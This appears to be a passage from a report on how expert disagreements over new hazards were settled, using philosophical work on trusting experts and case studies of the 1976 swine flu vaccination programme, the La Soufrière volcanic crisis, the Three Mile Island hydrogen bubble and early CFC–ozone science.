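# How divided expert opinion on new hazards was resolved, from 1976 to the AI risk debate

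## What it means for experts to split over a new hazard

When a danger is new, qualified experts often disagree about how serious it is, and most of the people who must act on their advice cannot check the science. In this report, a new hazard is a danger with no record of past cases similar enough to give a reliable frequency. A virus that has just crossed into humans qualifies, but house fires don't, because insurers can count them. An expert split is a dispute in which people with relevant credentials give incompatible answers about how large a danger is or what causes it.

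An essay in UnHerd, an online magazine, uses nuclear physics in 1933 to illustrate the position of a layperson listening to experts disagree. The radiochemist Frederick Soddy had argued as early as 1909 that splitting atoms could release enough energy to power cities or destroy them. Ernest Rutherford, a physicist of at least equal standing, called talk of atomic power "moonshine" because experimenters had to fire so many protons to hit one lithium nucleus that they spent far more energy than they got back. A newspaper reader could not have found the flaw in either man's physics. The day after Rutherford's remark, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split its neighbours, so the process could produce more energy than it used.

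According to the essay, a layperson in 1933 should have been uncertain and somewhat frightened, and should feel the same about artificial intelligence now, since its pioneers disagree just as sharply. That seems right as a starting point, but it gives a government little help in deciding what to do. "Uncertain" covers everything from a 5% chance to a 95% chance, and a health minister has to order the vaccine or not order it. A government needs to know whether anything an outsider can see narrows that range.

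### What the experts disagree about

Some disputes are over facts, such as whether ten years of mobile phone use raises the risk of a brain tumour. Others are over causes. In the mid-1980s scientists agreed that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning each spring, but disagreed about whether chemicals or air movements were responsible. Still others are over what to do, such as whether a lockdown prevents enough deaths to justify the economic and psychological harm it causes.

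Experts may disagree about the facts, the causes or what to do, and these disputes end in different ways. More data can close a dispute over facts. Settling a dispute over causes takes an observation for which the rival views predict different results; without one, each camp can fit the new data into its own account. A dispute over what to do can continue even when experts agree completely on the science, because people value lives, money and liberty differently.

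Real disputes mix all three, which makes it harder to tell who the experts are. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), recalls that economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect health effects of COVID-19 lockdowns. An expert on how viruses evolve may have no special competence to weigh those effects against the infections prevented.

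### Two meanings of being right

Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a new type of dam failing this year at 10%, a second puts it at 1%, and the dam holds. That is only weak evidence against the first engineer's forecast, although most people would say that the second engineer was right. The first gave the dam a 90% chance of holding and the second gave it 99%, so a listener who began with equal trust in both should now favor the second by about 52 to 48. If the dam had failed, the same listener should have favored the first by ten to one. A country that ignores ten independent warnings of a 10% risk, all of them accurate, has about a 65% chance of suffering at least one disaster.

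In *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, Dan Gardner applies the point to the forecasters who gave Donald Trump a 10% or 20% chance of winning the presidency in 2016. Gardner calls it the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" to declare them wrong because Trump won. He adds that the smaller the stated probability, the more likely it is that the forecast was off, which agrees with the dam calculation.

An expert can be right by outcome, meaning that later events bore out the expert's view, or right on the evidence, meaning that the view was the one best supported by what people knew at the time. Either can be true without the other. Rutherford was wrong by outcome but arguably right on the evidence about the one process he had measured. Governments can also err in two ways. A false alarm is a warning followed by costly action against a harm that would not have occurred even without that action. A miss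 is a real danger that officials dismissed or acted on too late.

People find it hard to keep the two meanings apart. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates, told them how each turned out, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, yet they still rated the thinking higher when the result was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found the same bias.

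### Nine signals an outsider might use

A signal here is something visible before the outcome was known that might have shown which experts to believe. The standard list comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *Experts* (2001), he proposed five sources of evidence for a novice facing two experts who contradict each other: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy accepts that people use all five, but argues that in long-running disputes a novice cannot apply any of them reliably.

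Goldman concedes that a novice usually can't tell whether an argument's technical premises are true or how strongly they support its conclusion. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every point the other raises and the other leaves points unanswered, which suggests that the first has the better command of the subject. Levy replies that a well-prepared advocate for an industry will produce smooth answers too, and will often outshine an honest scientist with no training in debate.

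A listener can easily count how many experts agree, but Goldman shows that the count can mislead. Suppose an expert would declare a hazard real 80% of the time if it were real, and 20% of the time if it were not. Her warning then multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by four. A second warning from an equally good expert working independently multiplies them by four again, for a total of sixteen. But if the second expert is just as likely to echo the first whether or not the hazard is real, the second opinion leaves the odds unchanged, and so would a hundredth opinion formed the same way. This holds even if the second expert echoes the first only 40% of the time, provided the 40% is the same in both cases. Levy accepts the mathematics but doubts that outsiders can use it, because scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and telling healthy reliance from herding takes knowledge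 of the particular field.

Credentials reflect the judgment of those who award them, so they have the same weakness. In lasting disputes, both sides also have them. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who lent his name to the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder to see, since the colleagues who might expose it share it. Levy adds that each side usually accuses the other of being swayed by its interests. Critics of climate scientists, for example, point out that they depend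 on grants.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which almost nobody can verify now but anyone there can check on the day. An expert who repeatedly gets such claims right must know something. Levy objects that in the disputes that persist, people contest the record itself. Researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, even though deaths are among the easier things to count. With a new hazard, there is also no record on the very thing in dispute, so a listener has to judge experts by how they did on related questions.

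Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem and work on making trust in experts better founded. His argument is strong against anyone who expects a checklist to settle an ongoing controversy. It leaves open whether some signals did better than others in disputes that have since ended, a question past cases can help answer. It also sets the fair standard that a signal counts only if an outsider could have read it at the time.

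Four more signals join Goldman's five in the cases below.

The idea of fit between an expert's discipline and the question comes from philosophers' work on epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field judges a question in another. Trespassers are usually less reliable than specialists, although the boundaries between fields can be unclear. Levy points out that climate science draws on physics, so a physicist who judges a climate question is not necessarily trespassing.

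Outsiders have more to go on when experts describe a mechanism whose steps can each be checked than when they give only a conclusion. Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction required that a splitting nucleus release neutrons, that it release more than one, and that those neutrons split other nuclei. Laboratories could test each step long before anyone had built a bomb. Such a mechanism can still lead to a wrong answer if a step is missing or if small errors in each step multiply.

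Predictions made in advance are Goldman's eclipse on a shorter timescale. They tell a listener most when the rival expert has predicted something different, and very little when they are vague enough to survive any result. (Formal scoring of experts, which needs many stated probabilities, belongs to the later comparison of cases.)

The last sign is willingness to revise. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people with sound warnings give their data to other experts and invite them to refute it, according to MIT News. In his account, those experts "could never prove my data wrong". But many cranks would also say that no one had refuted them. A better sign is that an expert has said in advance what result would change their mind, or has already changed it publicly in response to a result.

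### Why past disputes look clearer than they were

Anyone who tests these signals on past cases already knows how those cases ended. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Participants read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some groups were first told how the event had ended, though for most of these groups the stated ending was false. People who were told no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

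Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated that detail 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. This is the more serious problem for a search for signals, because a clue that looks decisive now may have been one of many equally striking clues at the time.

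The size of hindsight bias is less certain than its fame suggests. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. A retrospective on the literature, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. It found that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it. The sensible precaution is to set out what each side knew, and when, before giving the result.

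The preparedness paradox distorts the record differently, because successful precautions remove the evidence that they were needed. If engineers warn that a river will flood a town unless it raises the levee, and the town raises it and stays dry, people may conclude that the engineers exaggerated, even though the warning was about what would happen if the levee was not raised. Officials can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit their precautions for any non-event, and the lack of a flood is not enough to show that they are wrong. A comparison helps, ideally with a similar town that faced the same river and did nothing.

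People also remember the lone experts who were ignored and turned out to be right, and forget most of the lone experts who were wrong. Clarke and R.P. Eddy based a book on stories of the first kind. *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber, 2017) describes the "Cassandra coefficient" they drew from these cases, a set of 24 factors for spotting the next neglected warning, named after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The factors include an off-putting personality and a danger that has never occurred before. But a trait common among vindicated dissenters is useful only if it is rarer among mistaken ones, which cannot be determined from vindicated dissenters alone.

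Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a professional investor's review of the book, makes the objection from experience. One of the book's heroes foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, but thousands of comparably competent people warn about one company or another. The reviewer ignores most of them because the correct warnings look so much like the mistaken ones. The warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud were correct, but they ranked as fairly low priority when the reviewer applied the coefficient to them.

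### The choice of cases

Collections of past warnings tend to be one-sided. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contained only misses, in which action on a real hazard came too late. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit false alarms and found none suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation and accepted four as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. They judged that about a third of the 88 were real risks and that the science was still unsettled for another third.

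The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different proportion. According to a review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list and found 18 warnings valid and 13 not. Mazur counted warnings, whereas Hansen and Tickner counted accusations of overreaction, and accepted one only if a government had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Their count of four is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't measure how often warnings in general prove false. Mazur also found that valid warnings had more often come from ordinary research at recognised institutions than from government agents or campaigners, and that the amount of media hype made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT doesn't fit this pattern well, because she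 wrote as a journalist and citizen.

This report covers disputes in which the hazard was new, people with relevant credentials contradicted one another in public, and governments had to decide before the argument was over. They include false alarms, missed hazards, and cases that are still unresolved. Because the disputes are well documented and mostly famous, not a random sample, counting them cannot show how often alarmed experts are right. Comparing them can show whether a signal that worked in one dispute failed in another. They appear in the order in which they peaked, beginning with swine flu in 1976, except that the two phases of the ozone dispute are kept together and the millennium bug is placed beside nuclear winter. AI risk comes last, and nobody yet knows its outcome.

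## Swine flu, La Soufrière and Three Mile Island, 1976 to 1979

Between early 1976 and the spring of 1979, officials in three emergencies had to choose between experts who contradicted each other, with weeks to decide in one case and minutes in another. A new influenza virus appeared at an American army base, the volcano La Soufrière in the French Caribbean began to shake and throw out ash, and hydrogen collected inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The feared catastrophe did not happen in any of the three cases, but some alarms were better founded than others, and the experts who turned out to be right did not always have good reasons.

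### Swine flu, 1976

In January and February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, a training base in New Jersey, came down with a respiratory illness. Most had an ordinary strain of flu, but four had a different virus, and one of them left his sick bed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, who later co-wrote the government's study of the episode, told WNYC Studios that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus as swine flu, the type that had caused the 1918–19 pandemic. Blood tests then suggested that a few hundred recruits had caught it, so it could pass from person to person.

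The 1918 pandemic had killed about half a million Americans. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had each begun when a flu virus appeared with surface proteins most people had never been exposed to, and in 1976 hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the swine type. Some specialists also believed that pandemics occurred roughly once a decade, which would make one due by the end of the 1970s. But the swine virus had caused only one outbreak, in crowded barracks in midwinter, with one death, and nobody had found it spreading outside the base. The comparison with 1918 rested on a resemblance between surface proteins, which is a poor guide to how deadly a strain will be.

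The CDC's outside advisers agreed in March that manufacturers should start making vaccine soon, because growing the virus in hens' eggs took time. There was less agreement on how to use it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wanted to vaccinate nearly the whole population in the autumn without waiting for an outbreak. Flu can cross a country in weeks, but vaccinating a country takes months, and in 1957 the vaccine had come too late to do much good. Russell Alexander, an adviser and professor of public health at the University of Washington, thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million people. He asked his colleagues at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead if the disease didn't spread, but nobody gave him an answer.

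On March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American, with the support of Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) found in *The Swine Flu Affair* that no one had given the decision-makers a probability. Sencer's memorandum described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter. The health secretary, David Mathews, passed the warning to the White House budget office as a projection that the virus would kill a million Americans. Mathews later explained that any chance above zero was enough, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had looked too low to act on.

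A numerical probability would not have changed whether someone who reasoned that way bought vaccine, but it could have changed whether they chose to inject it or stockpile it. Stockpiling is slower, and how much speed matters depends on how likely the outbreak is.

By the summer Sabin had changed his mind. No new outbreak had appeared, and he now argued for storing the vaccine and using it only if one did. The southern hemisphere's winter then passed without swine flu. This was about as good a test as the dispute offered, because a virus about to cause a pandemic should have had its best chance there. It was not conclusive, since supporters of the programme could point to 1918, when a mild spring wave had died down before the lethal autumn one. But they had never said what evidence would make them stop, so there was no agreement on what the winter without swine flu meant.

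The programme went ahead. The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover it, so in August Congress passed a law under which people who claimed the vaccine had harmed them would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. Injections began on October 1, and about 45 million people had received one by mid-December, although some counts are higher. In November doctors began to report that some recently vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis or death. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. That would have seemed trivial during a pandemic, but without one the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh the risk, and the government suspended the programme on December 16.

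The suspension also held back vaccine that protected against the ordinary flu then circulating. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, recalled in his introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair* that less than two weeks after taking office he had to decide whether to release it. He released it for people at high risk.

The feared swine flu pandemic never came. On the evidence at the time, Ford's decision in March to order vaccine was still a reasonable precaution against a small chance of a very large loss. His commitment in the same announcement to inject everyone in the autumn was much harder to defend, because nobody needed to decide that until the vaccine existed. Neustadt and Fineberg found seven faults, including "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided", overconfidence in theories built on thin evidence, and a failure to prepare for reconsideration. In their closing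 chapter, *Reflections*, they took it as obvious that Ford should not have been "out front". A president who has announced a mass vaccination programme in an election year can't easily switch to stockpiling the vaccine.

The political scientist Alfred de Grazia put the number vaccinated at 48 million. He listed the seven faults in *Disaster Prediction and Political Decision*, which proposed research into whether they had also contributed to another false alarm in 1976, on Guadeloupe.

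### La Soufrière, 1976

About 75,000 people lived around La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. They knew that in 1902, on nearby Martinique, a glowing cloud of gas and rock from Montagne Pelée had destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre and killed nearly 30,000 people.

The experts disagreed about what was driving the activity. In a steam-driven, or phreatic, eruption, hot rock turns groundwater to steam, which blasts out pieces of old rock. In a magmatic eruption, molten rock reaches the surface and can produce a cloud like the one at Saint-Pierre. Steam explosions may be all that happens, or a magmatic eruption may follow.

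*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) includes a timeline of who said what and when. Instruments normally recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month, but between March and early July 1976 they recorded 2,713. On April 23, Michel Feuillard, who ran the local observatory, said nothing was likely to happen for four months. A week later he said an eruption was probable in July or August if the unrest continued. The first explosion came on July 8, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order.

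Haroun Tazieff, France's best-known volcanologist, arrived with a small team five days later and told people they could go home. *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (Tazieff, 1976) gives his reasons. The ash was all old rock, and plants beside the crack had died at temperatures no higher than that of boiling water. Water from the vents had become less acidic, going from pH 1.1 to pH 4.6 in three days. Tazieff also argued that La Soufrière had never erupted violently in recorded history, and that other Antillean islands, such as Montserrat, had gone through earthquake crises without an eruption.

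His written advice was more careful than his reputation suggests. He promised about a week of calm, renewed each day for as long as nothing changed, and listed the continuing earthquakes and sulphurous gas as grounds for caution. He also warned that a longer and stronger eruption would be much harder to interpret. Before leaving for Ecuador, he recommended calling John Tomblin, the head of the volcano monitoring unit in Trinidad, if activity increased.

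As activity at La Soufrière increased, Tomblin gave the authorities odds on August 10, which nobody had done for swine flu. He estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or one in eight overall. Two days later, observers examined fresh ash under a microscope and reported that 40% of it was new volcanic glass. Glass forms when magma cools quickly, so this seemed to show that magma was already close to the surface. Robert Brousse, a volcanologist from Paris who headed the government's scientific committee, joined Tomblin and Feuillard in telling officials that the process was irreversible and that people had to leave.

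The prefect, the French state's representative on the island, had already begun moving people on August 12. On August 15 he ordered all of the roughly 73,600 people in the danger zone to leave, and about 2,000 refused. The next day Brousse said he expected an explosion of 30 megatons, and the prefect put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. The official estimate of danger had risen from about 12% to 99.99% in six days. The glass report and a magnitude 4.2 earthquake justified some increase, but far less than that. The prefect was also under pressure to appear cautious, because the president of France had visited in May and asked for a policy of zero risk.

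#### The quarrel over the glass

Claude Allègre, a geochemist, became director only on August 8 of the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP), which ran the observatory and employed Tazieff. He reached the island on August 28, when the danger zone had been empty for nearly two weeks. He defended keeping people away, though he is often remembered as the man who evacuated Guadeloupe. Tazieff returned on August 29 and contradicted Brousse. On August 30 an explosion caught Tazieff and Allègre at the summit and injured Tazieff, who still said the next day that residents could safely come back to work in the daytime.

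A week after the explosion, Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff proposing to abolish the volcanology service that Tazieff ran. He gave administrative reasons: the service was skeletal, and Tazieff travelled too much to run the larger structure that would replace it. In October the institute's board removed Tazieff. An outsider could have read this as the profession's verdict on him or as an institute punishing the man who embarrassed it, but neither reading was evidence about what the ash contained. According to Global Chance's *L'affaire de la Soufrière*, nobody seriously debated the quality of the measurements or the interpretations people drew from them.

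New samples and better microscopes settled whether the ash contained fresh glass. On September 19 the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States reported no fresh glass in the ash of July 8, and Allègre himself told the prefect the next day that there was none. Later samples contained no fresh glass either. In *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983) explained that observers who had examined the samples hurriedly had mistaken clumps of clay for glass. Real glass made up less than 10% of the ash, and it matched material lying around the volcano. Hincks and colleagues trace it to the last magmatic eruption, in about 1530.

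The evacuation continued because the absence of glass did not mean the volcano was safe. There were 2,315 earthquakes in October, about 154 times the normal monthly number. Officials opened some areas by day, then by night as well, and asked for an international committee. In November the committee approved the August evacuation in hindsight, judged the direct risk low and recommended that people go home. Most had done so by mid-December. The explosions started again in January, including some of the largest of the crisis. There were 26 explosions in all, none of them magmatic, and nobody died. The evacuation cost about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, not counting uninsured belongings and livestock.

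#### Was Tazieff right?

Tazieff was right about the outcome, but several of his arguments did badly against later evidence. *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008) compares the two. Geologists have since found that La Soufrière erupted violently more than once before European settlers began keeping records. Montserrat, which Tazieff had cited as an island that had earthquakes without an eruption, began a long and destructive eruption in 1995. At four other volcanoes, including Mount St Helens and Pinatubo, magma followed steam explosions after 53 to 186 days. Tazieff's observations of the ash and gas held up much better than his arguments from history.

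The cause of the La Soufrière crisis is still in dispute. Feuillard and colleagues call it a "still-born magmatic eruption", in which a magma chamber about 6 km down sent up extra heat and gas but little or no magma. Most volcanologists now prefer some version of this explanation. A rival explanation is that a blockage let steam pressure build up underground, without any change in the magma.

For the people living there, how much warning they would get was a more useful question than the cause. Tazieff argued in 1976, and again in *What is to be forecast* (1979), that a volcano reaches its violent climax during an eruption and not at the start, so people would have days to leave. Feuillard and colleagues counted at least two cases in the region in which a devastating cloud came less than two days after the start. Beauducel and Besson put the time needed for a complete evacuation at three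 days. If these figures are right, waiting for an unmistakable sign would usually have worked, but when it failed it would have killed a great many people. This was a factual dispute that could be checked against a small number of past eruptions, and it deserved more attention than the glass.

Hincks and colleagues tried to work out what the evidence justified at the time. They drew a network linking hidden events, such as magma rising, to observable signs, such as earthquakes, sulphur dioxide and glass. In 2007 they asked seven volcanologists to estimate the probability of each sign with and without the hidden event, and to give a range showing how unsure they were. The researchers could then use the observations recorded in 1976 to calculate the chance of each outcome over the following three months. For August 31, 1976, the network gave about a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40%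 chance of a magmatic one. Hincks and colleagues concluded that the evacuation was defensible but that the very definite views some scientists had expressed were not.

Those figures deserve some caution. The calculation counted the false report of glass as an observation because people believed it at the time, although the experts allowed for the chance of a mistake and gave earthquakes more weight. The seven experts also knew the outcome. Hindsight of the kind Fischhoff measured should have lowered their estimate of the chance of an eruption, which makes 40% more striking. But they had also seen the eruptions at Montserrat and Pinatubo, which would have raised it, and they admitted that they could not fully put themselves back in 1976. Even if the true figure was nearer Tomblin's one in eight, it was reasonable to move 73,000 people in August to protect them from a possible eruption like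 the one that destroyed Saint-Pierre. Keeping them away into December is harder to justify, since the evidence of magma had collapsed in September.

### The hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. By Friday, March 30, engineers knew that a bubble of hydrogen had collected at the top of the steel vessel that held the core. On the first day, some hydrogen had escaped into the surrounding building and burned in the air there. If the bubble exploded, it might break the vessel open and release far more radioactive material than the accident already had.

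At about 9:30 that evening Joseph Hendrie, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked Roger Mattson to find out how fast oxygen was forming in the reactor and whether the hydrogen could explode. According to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, Mattson later testified that Hendrie had done his own calculations and was "concerned with the answers". PBS's *Roger Mattson, Victor Stello and the Hydrogen Bubble* describes Mattson as the country's leading authority on emergency core cooling. He consulted specialists at several laboratories, and by Sunday morning he believed that the hydrogen bubble was at or near the point where it could burn.

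Victor Stello, an NRC engineer working at the plant, thought this was wrong. The reasoning goes as follows.

Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, and a gas that is nearly all hydrogen will not ignite until oxygen makes up about 5% of it. So everything depended on whether free oxygen was getting into the bubble. The reaction that had made the hydrogen could not supply any. When the fuel overheated, its zirconium casing took the oxygen out of steam and held on to it as solid zirconium oxide, leaving hydrogen gas behind:

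Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The only other source was radiolysis, in which radiation breaks water molecules into fragments, mainly H and OH. In pure water some of the OH fragments join in pairs to make hydrogen peroxide, H₂O₂, which then breaks down and gives off oxygen. Mattson's estimate assumed that oxygen made in this way was building up. But the water in the reactor was full of dissolved hydrogen, and there an OH fragment is much more likely to meet a hydrogen molecule than another OH:

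OH + H₂ → H₂O + H

The spare hydrogen atom then destroys a molecule of peroxide and frees another OH, which can start the cycle again:

H + H₂O₂ → H₂O + OH

Each cycle of the reaction turns one molecule of hydrogen and one of hydrogen peroxide into two of water. Hydrogen atoms remove dissolved oxygen in a similar way. The large amount of hydrogen that had caused alarm therefore kept oxygen from accumulating.

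The President's Commission explains that reactors of this type normally run with some hydrogen in the cooling water, and that the hydrogen recombines with the oxygen that radiation sets free. On Sunday morning, Stello argued to Harold Denton, the NRC's senior official at the site, that the same thing was happening at Three Mile Island.

President Jimmy Carter was due at Harrisburg airport at one o'clock that afternoon, so officials had little time to weigh the two views. Hendrie and Mattson met Denton and Stello in a hangar minutes before he landed. Mattson and Stello had not spoken since Friday morning. The laboratories supported Mattson, while Stello thought the calculation contained an error but could not yet prove it. Carter toured the plant anyway. That afternoon the two sides checked the chemistry with outside specialists, and by the end of the day they agreed that Stello was right.

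Mattson had the more relevant reputation and more experts on his side, so an outsider going by those signals would have backed the wrong side. But those experts were working on a question framed by Hendrie's worry, which made their support weaker evidence than their number suggested. Stello had a mechanism that a chemist could check step by step, and a fact about normal reactors that anyone in the industry could confirm. A governor or a president could not have judged the chemistry, but either could have asked why ordinary reactors don't fill with oxygen.

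On Friday, because of reports about radiation, Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, had advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. He kept that advice in place through the weekend and never ordered a general evacuation. He did not have to judge which engineer was right about the oxygen, because this limited step would have looked sensible either way, although it would not have been enough if the vessel had broken open. Tens of thousands of other people left on their own, many after a Saturday evening news report that the bubble might explode within days.

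### What it took to settle them

The dispute over the hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island lasted less than two days because a corrected calculation could settle it. Mattson and Stello accepted the same chemistry, so they had no reason to disagree once one of them could point to the reactions missing from the calculation. They might have resolved it sooner if they had talked on Saturday.

At La Soufrière, a good laboratory could have settled the dispute over the glass from a bag of ash, yet the first firm denial came 38 days after the first report. The prefect had emptied the danger zone in four days. Fast, independent analysis of the samples would have cost very little compared with the $342 million evacuation, and it would have removed the strongest argument for magma while most of the evacuees had been away for only a few days. It would not have shown what the volcano would do next, and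 people had to wait for the earthquakes to die down to learn that.

Only waiting could settle the dispute over swine flu, because no laboratory test in 1976 could show whether a virus that had spread among recruits would spread among civilians. That is the best argument for Alexander's position. When only time can settle a dispute, it is better to choose the precaution that does the least harm in the meantime, and stockpiled vaccine could not cause Guillain-Barré syndrome. If the pandemic had come, however, vaccination would have started more slowly.

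Agreement among the experts did not always reach the public. The President's Commission noted that the NRC made no effort to tell people that its fear of an explosion had been a mistake, and many went on believing that the reactor had nearly blown up. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) found in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* that many people on Guadeloupe still thought the authorities had exaggerated the danger for political reasons. La Soufrière has shown mild signs of unrest again since 1992, and the scientists who monitor it may one day have to ask the same towns to leave.

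## CFCs and the ozone layer before the ozone hole, 1974 to 1984

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. By the early 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners because they do not burn or smell and are barely toxic. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that these gases would slowly thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Unlike the eruption feared on Guadeloupe, which might have come within days, this harm would take most of a century to develop fully, and by 1984 nobody had measured a worldwide loss of ozone. Governments had to decide what to do based on a chemical argument and a forecast that kept changing.

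### How chlorine destroys ozone

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms, while ordinary oxygen has two. About 90% of the atmosphere's ozone is in the stratosphere, which begins 12 to 15 km up and ends at about 50 km. At ground-level pressure, all the ozone in the atmosphere would form a layer only a few millimetres thick. Yet it absorbs nearly all of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and possibly harm to crops and marine life.

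Sunlight makes ozone by splitting oxygen molecules into single atoms, which then join other oxygen molecules:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

A loose oxygen atom can also meet an ozone molecule and turn it back into ordinary oxygen. That reaction is slow, but chlorine provides a faster route to the same result:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again. Rowland (1991), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules on average before it sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out as hydrochloric acid.

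According to Richard Stolarski's *History of the study of atmospheric ozone*, a chemist had noticed in 1907 that chlorine gas speeds up the breakdown of ozone. In 1972 Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone were studying whether exhaust from the planned space shuttle could harm the ozone layer, and a colleague told them, "Chlorine destroys ozone. Everybody knows that!" The shuttle would release too little chlorine to matter worldwide, but Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a much larger source.

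### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Their argument had five steps, and scientists could test the first four without waiting for the ozone layer to thin.

1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere, because they hardly dissolve in water and react with almost nothing there. If so, the amount in the air should roughly match all that industry had ever made, and by 1974 measurements showed that it did.
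2. Air movements carry the gases into the stratosphere. Balloons can collect samples there.
3. Above about 20 km, ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground splits CFC molecules and releases chlorine. Molina and Rowland measured in the laboratory which wavelengths the molecules absorb.
4. The chlorine attacks ozone. Chemists can time each reaction in the laboratory, and instruments can look in the stratosphere for chlorine monoxide, ClO, which forms when a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. Several teams had found it by 1981.
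5. Enough chlorine stays active for long enough to reduce the total amount of ozone. This depends on dozens of competing reactions, so only a computer model could estimate it, and only decades of waiting could check it directly.

Cicerone wrote in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to a 1982 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, that field measurements had supported every element of the theory. He had helped work out the chlorine reactions, so he was not a neutral judge. But the industry's review, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), mostly found fault with the quantities the models calculated. For example, measurements showed much less chlorine monoxide than the models calculated at 25 km, and more above 40 km.

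The most serious challenge to the theory was the possibility that something near the ground was removing CFCs. The association was funding research into whether desert sand did so, and early results from a monitoring network suggested that only half of one common CFC might reach the stratosphere. A large enough loss at ground level would have undermined the theory's first step, that CFCs survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, but nobody found one. By 1991, comparisons of past emissions with the amount still in the air gave lifetimes of about 75 and 110 years for the two main CFCs, within the ranges that Rowland and Molina had published in 1975.

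### A forecast that kept moving

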